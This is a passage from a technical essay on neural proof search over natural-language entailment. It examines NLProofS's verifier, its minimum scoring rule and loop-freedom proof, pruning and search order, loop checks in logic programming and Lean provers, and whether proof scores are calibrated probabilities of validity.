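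The prover was clearly the main bottleneck. But the oracle corrects only one kind of verifier error, the false rejection of reference steps. The ordinary verifier still scores every other step, so any invalid step it would accept still gets a high score. The test therefore doesn't show how much results would improve if the verifier reliably rejected invalid steps, as soundness requires.

### Do the reference steps follow?

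The verifier learns what counts as a valid step from the reference proofs, so any looseness in those proofs affects its scores. One example from Dalvi and colleagues concludes that sodium chloride is a compound, from the premises that a compound is made of two or more chemically combined elements and that sodium chloride is made of two chemically combined elements. This follows if the first premise defines compounds, but not if it only describes them. Another example concludes that an animal's shell "is usually hard for protection", from the premises that the shell is usually hard and that hard things can be used for protection. This conclusion adds a purpose that is in neither premise.

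Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* that the field never had a clear standard for determining how often this happens. They looked at two earlier collections in which people had judged steps written by models. Annotators agreed 70% of the time on steps from Entailer and 61% of the time on steps from GPT-3. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.34 for the Entailer collection and 0.31 for the GPT-3 one. These were not EntailmentBank's own reference steps, so the figures don't give an error rate for its proofs, but they suggest that two careful people would often disagree about what that rate was.

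The instructions for those collections were only to judge whether the reasoning went wrong. Weir, Sanders and colleagues instead rated steps from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether each premise is relevant, whether it is redundant and whether the premises together are sufficient. They used a list of more than 30 conditions to decide the ratings. Agreement rose to 79% and alpha to 0.53, still far from perfect.

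The resulting collection, RDTE, contains about 1,000 steps from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Only 27% of them scored at least 4 for sufficiency, the threshold for counting as valid. One step that failed concluded that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that the canyon's landscape changed partly by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All are true, but they don't connect erosion with the widening.

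A formal theorem prover may not settle human disagreements about whether a step is valid, because the sentences must first be translated into logic. If a proof fails, either the translation or the step could be wrong. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* treats EntailmentBank's steps as correct and trains a model to translate them so that the conclusion can be derived. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) instead uses the failed proof to rewrite the explanation. Neither paper measures how many of the original steps were strictly valid.

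### What a better verifier adds

NLProofS shows the effect of adding a verifier to a search, and RDTE made it possible to test the effect of replacing one verifier with another. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 24,000 steps in each of two subject areas, following their rating instructions, then trained smaller models on those ratings. The smaller models became the verifiers in TreeWise, a successor to NELLIE that also answers multiple-choice questions by searching for proofs.

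With the rest of the system unchanged, the new verifiers raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.2% on EntailmentBank's questions and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. The proofs also got better scores for their weakest step, but GPT-4 assigned those scores using the same instructions that had produced the training data. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because it depends only on the answers.

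These gains are several times larger than the 1.5 points in NLProofS. The systems and measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but multiple-choice questions do give a verifier more bad proofs to reject. Most of the options are false, and a system that can write a convincing proof for any of them needs a way to tell which proofs are bad.

### Hypotheses without a proof

RuleTaker also requires a system to decide whether to accept a hypothesis, because it must classify each one as provable, disprovable or neither. The usual EntailmentBank task doesn't require this decision, since every hypothesis has a proof.

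To adapt NLProofS to RuleTaker, Yang and colleagues had it try to prove both the hypothesis and its negation. For instance, it would look for a proof that Bob is green and another that he isn't. A simple classifier then used the two proof scores to choose among the three answers. They tested it on about 26,000 problems whose proofs were at most three steps deep:

| System | Correct answers (%) | Correct proofs (%) |
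|---|---|---|
| NLProofS | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| No prover likelihood | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| No verifier score | 67.0 | 91.4 |
| No search | 64.3 | 84.2 |
| ProofWriter | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Without the verifier's score, NLProofS could still write most of the proofs, but it was much worse at choosing the right answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the prover's training data. They left out hypotheses that could be neither proved nor disproved, and negated false ones to make them true. The prover was therefore trained only on valid steps leading to true hypotheses, and learned to give such steps a high likelihood. Unlike the verifier, whose training included damaged steps, it had no examples from which to learn to give bad steps a low likelihood.

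The 32-point drop shows how much a design whose prover receives the hypothesis depends on the verifier when some hypotheses have no proof. RuleTaker itself doesn't require a verifier, since ProofWriter, which has none and lists what follows from the facts and rules, did slightly better than NLProofS.

Yang and colleagues also repeated Bostrom and colleagues' EntailmentBank test, which compares supported hypotheses with unsupported ones taken from other questions. With distractors among the facts, NLProofS scored the supported hypothesis in a random pair higher 91% of the time, compared with 86% for SCSearch and 65% for EntailmentWriter. This fits the explanation from RuleTaker, but the test was too easy to be strong evidence. The unsupported hypotheses share few words with the facts, and a basic RoBERTa classifier trained for the task got almost everything right.

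### Reasoning or surface cues

RuleTaker could have a similar weakness, because a model can score well on synthetic logic problems without learning to reason. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this using BERT, the 2018 language model on which RoBERTa is based. Their problem set, SimpleLogic, is much like RuleTaker's but simpler. Each problem contains facts and rules about Alice, such as "If smart, evil", and the model must decide whether another statement about her can be proved.

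They first worked out a set of parameters that makes BERT apply the rules step by step, which showed that it can solve these problems. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on problems generated by one of two methods. One method draws facts and rules at random and computes which statements follow. The other first decides at random which statements are true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every SimpleLogic problem, so a model that had learned the rules of logic should do equally well on either.

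After training on problems generated by one method, BERT correctly answered 95.5% of new six-step problems from that method, but only 57.3% of six-step problems from a second method, where random guessing would give 50%. Training on both kinds together fixed this, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the second method slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

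BERT had learned statistical cues, the simplest of which is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "yes". This correlation comes from logic rather than careless design. Zhang and colleagues could remove most of this cue by balancing their data, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once is infeasible.

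The NLProofS verifier's task is easier than BERT's was here, since it judges one step and doesn't have to search through dozens of irrelevant rules. But the program that damages its training steps may introduce its own cues. Removing a premise shortens the input, for example, and Yang and colleagues negated sentences by putting "I don't think" in front of them, which could be another cue. They also trained and tested on problems from the same generator, so the verifier could have scored 99.3% either by following the logic or by relying partly on such cues.

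### Results since 2022

Scores on EntailmentBank rose slowly after NLProofS. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and reward, to teach a T5 model of the same size to choose premises. SEER had no verifier, yet it scored 34.7% with distractors, against 33.3% for NLProofS, and 40.6% without distractors, against 38.9%. During training, a step earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference tree, −0.5 if the finished proof didn't use it and −1 otherwise. This is a sensible way to raise an exact-match score, but it also trains the model to prefer the annotators' proof to an equally good alternative.

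Large language models did worse than NLProofS and SEER in these tests. In October 2022, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Codex, two OpenAI models, seven example proofs each. GPT-3 matched 12.3% of the validation proofs with distractors and Codex matched 14.4%, compared with 37.1% for the far smaller NLProofS. Chen and colleagues tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on the full-corpus task, where it scored between 10.5% and 11.0% depending on the prompting method, compared with 12.9% for SEER.

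In *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose steps, score how likely each was to lead to the hypothesis, and keep the best. They measured the overlap between its steps and the reference steps on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.18 on EntailmentBank, up from 0.13 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step without this search, and 0.83 on PrOntoQA, a synthetic dataset. Weak reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the gap between the two datasets. EntailmentBank's proofs branch more, and a model that has seen only three examples also has to guess how the annotators divided the argument into steps. The overlap fell steeply for deeper proofs, as expected if either problem grows with length.

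More recently, *Empowering Tree-structured Entailment Reasoning* (2024) reported better proofs from tuning a large language model to write intermediate conclusions. *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains over earlier systems. Its method resembles SEER, but the rewards depend on whether each step is logically consistent, which the method checks using natural logic. Natural logic works out relations such as entailment and contradiction directly from the wording of sentences.

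Exact-match scores for the much stronger language models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the GPT-4 results are too old to indicate how those models would do. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because a model could gain marks by learning the annotators' habits without reasoning any better, and even a model that reasoned perfectly would lose marks whenever it chose a different valid proof.

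## What does a score that never rises along a proof guarantee?

NLProofS uses a minimum rule, which never gives a conclusion a higher score than any of its premises. This guarantees that the finished proof can't be circular and that the program can discard certain low-scoring derivations without losing the highest-scoring proof. Both guarantees would hold even if the verifier assigned its scores at random, but the benchmark results depend on how good the models are.

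### Why the proof graph has no loops

A loop is a chain of steps that leads from a sentence back to itself. The proof graph in NLProofS keeps only one step leading to each sentence, so a step that closed a loop would replace the earlier support for its conclusion, and every sentence in the loop would then depend on itself.

Yang and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the search starts from a graph without loops. Suppose sentence *v* supports sentence *u*, directly or through other steps, and the prover now proposes a step with *u* as a premise and *v* as its conclusion.

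1. A conclusion's score is the minimum of its step score and its premises' scores, so it is at most the score of each premise.
2. The same holds along a whole chain of steps. Since *v* supports *u*, the score of *u* is at most the score of *v*.
3. The program computes a tentative score for *v* from the proposed step. Because *u* is one of the premises, this tentative score is at most the score of *u*.
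4. The tentative score is therefore at most the score that *v* already has.
5. The program replaces a step only if the new score is strictly higher, so it ignores the proposal.

A proposal with a new conclusion can't close a loop either, since nothing depends on that conclusion yet.

The same reasoning applies to a step that repeats one of its premises word for word, so the graph update would ignore the copy even if the verifier accepted it. No step can replace a supporting fact, because supporting facts already have the highest possible score. The hypothesis can't be part of a loop because, by definition, it can't serve as a premise in a proof graph.

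Without loops, every path back from the hypothesis must end at a supporting fact. Yang and colleagues describe the extracted proof as a tree. If two steps share a premise, the program must write out that premise's derivation twice to get a tree, which is always possible.

### Averaging the scores breaks the guarantee

Suppose NLProofS instead scored each conclusion as the mean of its step score and the average score of its premises. The table compares the two rules, starting from a supporting fact *a* with a score of 1.

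| Proposed step | Step score | With the minimum | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *v* | 0.2 | *v* scores 0.2 | *v* scores (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 |
| *v* → *u* | 1.0 | *u* scores 0.2 | *u* scores (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 |
| *u* → *v* | 0.9 | 0.2 again, so the program ignores the step | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the step replaces *a* → *v* |

With averaging, *u* and *v* now depend on each other, and neither has any connection to *a*. When the program passes on the new score of *v*, *u* rises to 0.925, which raises *v* to about 0.91, which raises *u* again. In exact arithmetic, this updating would never finish. The scores approach 0.93 for *v* and 0.97 for *u*, although the only evidence for either was a step that scored 0.2.

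This example comes from applying the update rule of NLProofS to a different formula, not from an experiment. The proof fails here because a strong step can give a conclusion a higher score than a weak premise, so the score of *u* no longer has to stay below the score of *v*.

Multiplying the scores would be safe, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never higher than any of them. Dalvi and colleagues first used a rule that multiplies the inference score by the average of the premises' scores. That rule would not be safe in a graph like this one, because a strong second premise can raise the average above the weaker premise's score.

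The minimum rule also needs the program to ignore ties. In the last row of the table, the new score for *v* equals the old one. If the program accepted equal scores, *u* → *v* would replace *a* → *v* and close the loop. Ties are common with the minimum, since one weak step caps the score of everything derived from it.

The remaining condition is that the search starts without loops. The greedy proof normally satisfies this condition, because each step can cite only sentences already available. But the proof could derive the same sentence twice, the second time from a consequence of the first, and merging the two copies without comparing their scores would create a loop. Adding the greedy proof to the graph one step at a time, under the usual update rule, would prevent such loops.

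A program could also keep averaging and check for loops directly. Before accepting *u* → *v*, it would trace everything that *u* depends on and reject the step if it found *v*. This works with any scoring rule but requires searching the graph, whereas NLProofS only has to compare two numbers.

### Dropping a derivation without losing the best proof

The minimum rule also limits the score an unfinished proof can reach. Suppose the greedy proof of *h* from *a* and *b* scores 0.7, and the prover then derives a new sentence, *i3*, with a score of 0.6. Any proof of *h* that uses this derivation scores at most 0.6, so the program can drop the derivation. It could also drop one that scored exactly 0.7, because that could at best produce a tie.

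Only the derivation is hopeless, though. The sentence *i3* may still be useful if the prover finds a better way to derive it:

| Step | Step score | Score of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* → *h* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *a*, *c* → *i3* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *b*, *d* → *i4* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *i4*, *c* → *i3* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *i3*, *d* → *h* | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the program had put *i3* on a list of forbidden sentences after the second step, it would have rejected the fourth step and finished with 0.7.

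The first derivation of *i3* can never improve, because its own step score is 0.6. A derivation with a good step score and a weak premise may improve later, if the premise gains a better derivation. The program can therefore permanently discard a step only if the step's own score is no higher than the current score of *h*. It has to keep any other step and reconsider it when one of its premises improves.

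NLProofS doesn't do this. Suppose the prover had proposed the last step in the table early, while *i3* still scored 0.6. The tentative score for *h* would have been 0.6, below the existing 0.7, so the program would have ignored the step without recording it. When *i3* later rose to 0.8, the program would have passed the new score only to sentences that depended on *i3* in the graph, which would not have included *h*. The prover would have had to propose the same step again to find the better proof. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their update rule.

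Keeping only the best derivation of each sentence involves a similar risk. *Tabling with Sound Answer Subsumption* (Vandenbroucke, Piróg and colleagues, 2016) studies this risk in Prolog systems that store answers in a table and can keep just the best one. In its example, a property *p* holds for 0 and 1. If it holds for 1, it also holds for 2, and if it holds for 0, it also holds for 3. The largest number with the property is 3, but two of the systems, XSB and B-Prolog, returned 2. They had discarded 0 when they found the larger number 1, so they could no longer derive 3.

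Vandenbroucke and colleagues give a condition that rules out such errors. Roughly, the best consequence of all the answers must also be a consequence of the best answers alone. Shortest paths meet this condition because a longer route to a town is never a better start for the rest of the journey. NLProofS would meet it too if what the prover could do next depended only on which sentences it had, but the prover's input also includes the steps in the partial proof, which affect both its proposals and the likelihoods that go into the step scores. The minimum rule therefore allows the search to discard a derivation that would have led the prover to propose the step it needed, though this may be rare.

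### Settling sentences in order of score

A different order of search would remove the need to revise scores. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a network by repeatedly fixing the distance to the nearest place whose distance is not yet final. Knuth (1977), in *A Generalization of Dijkstra's Algorithm*, extended the idea to derivations, in which one conclusion may need several premises. Nederhof (2003), in *Weighted Deductive Parsing and Knuth's Algorithm*, sets out the procedure for costs, where lower is better. With scores, where higher is better, it becomes:

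1. Settle the supporting facts, each with a score of 1.
2. Find every unsettled sentence that a single step can derive from settled ones, and give it the best score that any such step provides.
3. Settle the sentence with the highest of these scores.
4. Stop if that sentence is the hypothesis. Otherwise return to step 2.

On the five steps in the last table, the algorithm first settles *i4* at 0.9. This makes the better derivation of *i3* available, so it settles *i3* at 0.8, and then *h* at 0.75. It never builds on the weak derivation of *i3*. Without *i4*, it would have settled *h* at 0.7 and ended the search before reaching *i3* at 0.6. The algorithm therefore does the safe kind of pruning without a separate rule.

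*The Generalized A\* Architecture* (Felzenszwalb and McAllester, 2011) proves for a more general algorithm that settled scores are final. Suppose the program is about to settle a sentence *x* at 0.8 although a proof of *x* with a score of 0.85 exists. Some step in that better proof must have premises the program has settled and a conclusion it hasn't. Since scores never rise on the way to *x*, that conclusion has a score of at least 0.85. The program would have settled it before *x*, so this situation can't occur.

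This argument needs two conditions that Knuth's theorem also requires. Improving a premise must never make the conclusion worse, and a conclusion must never score higher than any of its premises. The first condition justifies replacing a derivation with a better one, and the no-loop theorem uses only the second. Felzenszwalb and McAllester state the conditions for costs and list the maximum as one function that meets both. If the cost of a sentence is 1 minus its score, taking the maximum cost is equivalent to the minimum rule in NLProofS.

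*A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) applies the same algorithm to Datalog, a language of logical rules for databases, and states the second condition in algebraic terms.

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Nederhof describes a parsing method that violates the second condition and still gets the right answer. He also points out that the second condition is unnecessary if the items have a fixed order in which premises always come before conclusions. Parsers often have such an order, because they build long phrases from shorter ones, and averaging would then be harmless. English sentences in a proof have no such order, because the prover can derive *u* from *v* in one round and propose *v* from *u* in the next.

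Knuth's algorithm wastes time on high-scoring sentences that don't help prove the hypothesis, because it settles every sentence whose best score is higher than that of the hypothesis. There could be many of these in science questions, where most true consequences are irrelevant. Felzenszwalb and McAllester address this by adding an estimate of the remaining cost to each sentence's own cost, as the A* algorithm does for routes. The result is still optimal if the total never becomes more favorable from a premise to a conclusion. A learned relevance score, such as the one SCSearch uses to rank pairs of premises, is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

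NLProofS can't simply switch to Knuth's algorithm, because the algorithm needs a list of everything that follows in one step from the settled sentences, and the prover only samples a few possibilities. If the prover proposed a good step after the program had settled that step's conclusion at a lower score, the settled score would not have been final.

### Cuts that can lose the best proof

Pruning is lossless only when the program compares an upper limit on the score a derivation can reach with the score of a finished proof. Many common pruning methods make a different comparison.

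A fixed threshold doesn't depend on the finished proof's score, so it can exclude every proof of a hypothesis. If a program drops every sentence that scores below 0.5, and the best proof scores 0.45, it will find no proof. This can be reasonable when a weak proof is worse than none, as in Entailer and NELLIE, which both use thresholds. Under the minimum rule, the cut removes only proofs that score below the threshold. If the step scores are multiplied instead, the same threshold would also discard any chain of seven steps that each score 0.9.

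A fixed-width beam keeps a set number of the best partial proofs and drops the rest. Because it compares unfinished proofs with each other, it can drop one that would have finished with the highest score. In the earlier example with *i1* and *i2*, a beam of width one would have kept *i1* and lost the winning proof. A beam of width ten fails the same way if ten dead ends score higher than the conclusion the best proof needs. NLProofS also has a beam inside its prover, which was ten candidates wide in the timing tests. If the step a proof needs ranks eleventh or lower, it never reaches the verifier.

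In other systems, a low score can rise as the search proceeds. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a system that works backward from a theorem in formal mathematics. It splits each goal into subgoals, and a trained model called a critic estimates the chance of proving each open one. The value of a goal is the product of its subgoals' values. For example, a goal has a value of 0.1 if one of its two subgoals is already proved, with a value of 1, and the critic puts the other at 0.1. If the system then proves the second subgoal, the values of that subgoal and the goal both rise to 1.

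The number 0.1 was a prediction about the rest of the search, whereas a sentence's score in NLProofS records how well the program has derived it so far. It would therefore make no sense here to delete every goal whose value is below a finished proof's score. HyperTree Proof Search uses the values to decide how often to visit a goal. To work on a goal, it tries tactics, which are commands that prove the goal or reduce it to subgoals. It removes a branch only when every tactic it has tried there has failed. This can still lose a proof, because the system tries only the tactics its model samples.

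### When the search stops

NLProofS can miss the best proof because it stops after the first round that changes nothing. If it instead kept every step the prover proposed, gave each a fixed score, and stopped only when none of those steps could raise any sentence's score, the hypothesis's final score would be guaranteed to be the highest that any proof built from those steps could give it.

The argument starts from the supporting facts of any such proof, which score 1 in both the proof and the graph. If a step's premises score at least as high in the graph as in the proof, its conclusion must too, because otherwise the step could still raise the conclusion's score in the graph. Applying this to each step in turn shows that the hypothesis also scores at least as high in the graph as in the proof. This result isn't in Yang and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their definitions.

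The guarantee would still cover only the steps that the prover proposed, and an invalid step with a score of 0.95 would count the same as a valid step with that score.

The search must stop if the set of sentences and scored steps is fixed and finite. Every round but the last adds a sentence or raises a score, and no score ever falls. Under the minimum rule, each score is either 1 or one of the step scores, so only finitely many increases are possible. Averaging can keep creating new scores, as the climbing scores of *u* and *v* showed.

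A language model can keep writing new sentences, and each one counts as a change to the graph. Limiting sentence length makes the number of possible sentences finite, but still too large for the limit to help much in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. The search in NLProofS stopped within seconds on average, probably because the prover soon began to repeat its proposals, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the search will stop. SCSearch and NELLIE set explicit limits to avoid this problem. Dropping new sentences that score no higher than the hypothesis would help NLProofS stop sooner, although irrelevant sentences with high scores could still prolong the search.

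### The same claim in other words

The no-loop theorem applies only to sentences that match exactly. When EntailmentWriter copied a premise in the soil example, it changed "Planting trees increases the amount of trees in an environment" to "Plants trees increases the amount of trees in an environment." A person would see a botched copy, but a program that compares sentences as text would add it to the graph as a new conclusion.

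A longer circular argument can get through in the same way. It might go from *v* to *u* and then to *v′*, a paraphrase of *v*. The graph contains no loop, and *v′* still traces back to supporting facts through *v*, but a reader would notice that the last two steps had led back to the same claim.

The minimum rule limits the harm even here. The detour makes the proof longer, but *v′* can't score higher than *v*. With averaging, the scores from the earlier table would give *v* 0.6 and *v′* 0.85, so the program would prefer to build on the paraphrase. A check for exact loops would not prevent this, because no sentence occurs twice.

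A score that never rises along a proof doesn't guarantee that the proof avoids assuming its own conclusion. Suppose the prover can't derive "Planting trees prevents soil from washing away" from the available facts. It might write "Soil stays in place where people plant trees" as an intermediate conclusion, without adequate support, and then derive the hypothesis from that. The final step is valid and no two sentences are the same, so the problem would show only if the verifier gave the unsupported step a low score.

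A program could merge paraphrases by using a model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. This would remove many detours and let both wordings share the better derivation. But a wrong merger would transfer support from one claim to a different one. "Human activity can harm an ecosystem" and "human activity will harm an ecosystem" differ by one word, and NELLIE is an example of how easily a model can go from the first to the second.

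### Loop checks in logic programming and formal proof search

Logic programmers met the problem of loops much earlier, because Prolog searches backward from a question and can return to the same question forever. *An analysis of loop checking mechanisms for logic programs* (Bol, Apt and Klop, 1991) gives the example of a program that decides whether links lead from one point to another. The links run from *a* to itself, from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. When the question is whether *a* leads to *c*, Prolog follows the link from *a* to itself, returns to the same question and never tries the link to *b*.

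A loop check stops the search when it detects a repetition of this kind. Bol and colleagues call a loop check sound if it never loses an answer, and complete if it stops every endless line of search. Their "sound" is therefore closer to completeness in a proof search, because it concerns lost answers rather than invalid conclusions.

An obvious loop check, which stops the search whenever proving one statement requires proving another of the same form, can lose answers. Suppose that *A* is true of 0, that *A* is true of everything if it is true of anything, and that *B* is true of 1. Then 1 is both *A* and *B*. A program looking for something that is both can start by looking for something that is *A*. The general rule then requires it to find some possibly different thing that is *A*. The check treats this new goal as a repeat of the old one and stops the search, although only the first thing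 also has to be *B*. In this example, the check cuts off every successful line of argument.

Bol and colleagues then prove that no check can avoid both kinds of failure if it examines only the search so far and not the program. They describe an endless search in which each round adds one link to a chain. A complete check must stop this search after some number of rounds. Whatever that number is, they can write a program that behaves identically up to that point but whose only proof passes through the round where the check stops. A check that also examines the program can be both sound and complete for programs without function symbols, but the one they construct begins by finding all the answers, so it has no practical use.

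NLProofS avoids the difficulty because its sentences have no variables to fill in later. If a derivation of *v* uses *v* itself as an intermediate step, the part leading to that step is already a complete derivation of *v*. Replacing the whole derivation with that part shortens the proof and, with the minimum rule, never lowers its score.

*NanoProof* (2026) applies much the same argument to a system that proves theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The system discards a tactic if it leads to a goal that already appears on the path from the original theorem, since any proof of the repeated goal would also prove its earlier occurrence directly. In a representative run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics, so loops are common even when Lean accepts every step.

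Lean systems also need a way to tell when two goals are the same. *NanoProof* ignores differences in goal order, names and spacing. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes another Lean prover, treats two states as equivalent if their goals, assumptions and variable names match. Both tests compare form, so mathematically equivalent goals that look different can still count as separate. Paraphrases cause the same problem in English, though formal notation leaves less room for it.

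Merging equal goals turns the search tree into a graph, which can contain loops. *ProofEvolve* (2026) requires each proof attempt to be a finite graph without loops, and keeps alternative steps for the same goal side by side. HyperTree Proof Search also keeps alternatives. It marks a goal as solved only when some tactic finishes it or leaves only subgoals that are already solved, so two goals that lead only to each other are never marked as solved. A loop can waste the system's time, but it can't overwrite a good derivation as it did in the averaging example.

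Some forms of logic accept circular support. *Structural Resolution with Co-inductive Loop Detection* (2017) describes methods in which returning to an earlier goal can count as success. These methods suit definitions of infinite objects, such as an endless sequence that has the same form after its first item is removed. For proofs from supporting facts, the standard is the one Vandenbroucke and colleagues use for ordinary logic programs. It accepts only statements that follow from the program and excludes any that support themselves.

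## Does a high proof score mean that the conclusion follows?

NLProofS scores a proof by its lowest-scoring step, so a high proof score means that no step has a low score. Even if every step score is accurate, the proof as a whole can still be more likely invalid than valid, because the proof score ignores the doubt about all the other steps. In everyday reasoning, steps that people would normally accept one at a time can also lead to a conclusion that nobody would accept.

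### From step scores to the whole proof

Suppose that each step score is an accurate probability that the step is valid. (The scores in NLProofS are not, if only because they include the prover's likelihood.) For a proof whose steps have probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ,

max(0, 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]) ≤ P(all steps valid) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

The upper limit holds because all the steps can be valid only if the weakest one is. The lower limit holds because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the steps' error probabilities. Both limits hold however the errors are related. The probability that every step is valid equals the upper limit if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is. It equals the lower limit if no two steps are ever wrong together, which is possible only if the error probabilities add up to no more than 1. If the errors are independent,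 it is the product of the steps' probabilities of being valid.

The minimum rule therefore reports the best case:

| Proof | Minimum (best case) | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Seventeen steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Three steps is close to the average of 2.9 for NLProofS proofs on the validation set, and seventeen is the length of the longest proofs in EntailmentBank. The first row uses the share of NLProofS steps that Yang and colleagues judged valid by hand. Because they judged a sample of separate steps, the row is an illustration and not a measurement of whole proofs. The share of fully valid proofs could be near 0.77 if the invalid steps cluster in a few proofs, or near 0.31 if they are spread out. Some clustering seems likely, since a prover that misinterprets a fact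 may misuse it in more than one step, but the proof score doesn't measure how much there is.

These limits apply to the proof. The hypothesis might still follow from the supporting facts through a different proof, so the chance that it follows can be higher than the chance that this proof is valid.

The lower limit is a case of a general result in probability logic, the study of how doubt about premises carries over to conclusions. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that this limit cannot be improved if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

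Many small doubts can add up to a large one. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999 for each ticket. The statement that all the tickets will lose has a probability of 0, but the minimum rule would give it a score of 0.999.

Uncertainties in the supporting facts add up in the same way. If each of the four facts in the solar proof had an uncertainty of 0.02, the conclusion's uncertainty could be as high as 0.08 even if all three steps were strictly valid. NLProofS leaves out this uncertainty by giving every supporting fact a score of 1.

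Having more than one way to support a conclusion has the opposite effect. The philosopher Ernest Adams refined Suppes's result so that a premise counts for less when another premise could replace it. Suppose that a conclusion needs *p* and also needs either *q* or *r*, where *p* has an uncertainty of 1/11 and the other two have 2/11 each. Adding the three uncertainties gives an upper limit of 5/11 for the conclusion's uncertainty, but Adams's version gives *q* and *r* half weight, which lowers the limit to 3/11. NLProofS can't benefit from extra support because its graph keeps only one derivation of each sentence, so a conclusion backed by two quite different arguments that each score 0.7 still scores 0.7.

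### Can a score be read as a probability?

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the steps it scores 0.8 are valid. To test this, researchers need steps that people have labeled valid or invalid. They sort the steps into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its steps that are valid. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of steps in each bin:

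ECE = Σ (steps in bin / all steps) × |average score − share valid|

A useless verifier can do perfectly on this measure. If 77% of steps are valid, a model that gives every step a score of 0.77 has a calibration error of 0, yet its scores don't distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score too, which is the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for valid, 0 for invalid). The constant model gets a Brier score of 0.18, while a model that gave every valid step 1 and every invalid step 0 would get 0.

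Good calibration on average can also hide a bad error on one kind of step. Suppose 1,000 steps all score 0.9. Of these, 900 are routine and 95% of them are valid, while 100 are difficult and only 45% of them are valid. In total, 900 steps are valid, so a score of 0.9 is exactly right on average. Many proofs have one difficult step among several routine ones. The minimum rule scores such a proof 0.9, although it can't be valid more than 45% of the time, so the score is no longer even an upper bound on the chance that the proof is valid.

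Yang and colleagues describe their verifier's scores as well calibrated. Their supporting experiments compare results with and without the scores, which shows that the scores are useful but not that they match how often steps are valid. There is also reason to expect a mismatch, because the verifier learned from a mixture of reference steps and artificially damaged ones, and the proportion of invalid steps in that mixture is unrelated to how often the prover makes mistakes.

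Newer work measures calibration directly, mostly in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested their company's model on 16,548 labeled steps from math solutions. Its calibration error was 0.073, and a simple correction fitted to 100 labeled solutions reduced it to 0.011. Such corrections do not always carry over to harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the model to judge final answers, with a correction fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. It did well on ordinary problems, but on problems that the solver usually failed, it gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, and only 17% were.

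Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found a similar pattern in an existing process reward model. They compared its scores with the chance that a language model would reach the right answer from a partial solution, which they estimated by sampling many continuations. The scores were again too high, usually by more on harder problems, although the chance of success is a different target from the validity of a step. For five of the six language models tested, the calibration error was larger on AIME, a difficult competition, than on MATH500, a more ordinary problem set. For one of them it was 0.51 on AIME and 0.11 on MATH500.

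Park and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates only requires scores that rank them correctly. Calibration matters when a program uses the value of the score to make a decision. In one of their experiments, a program used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. The original scores were so high that it sampled only about one. The weakest language model then got 23% of the MATH500 problems right, compared with 48% when the program always sampled 64. With recalibrated scores, the model got 46% right with 64% as many samples as always sampling 64.

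A verifier can also rank steps in the wrong order. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) show a case in which a verifier scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct alternative at 0.76. When they rescored both steps many times with random parts of the verifier switched off, the wrong step's scores varied far more (a variance of 0.032 against 0.001), which suggests that step was unlike the verifier's training data. A search that takes the higher score will choose the wrong step, so a verifier's rare overestimates can affect the search more than their frequency suggests.

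### When good steps lead to a bad conclusion

The limits on joint validity assume that if every step is valid, the conclusion follows. This is true of strict validity but need not be true under EntailmentBank's looser, everyday standard.

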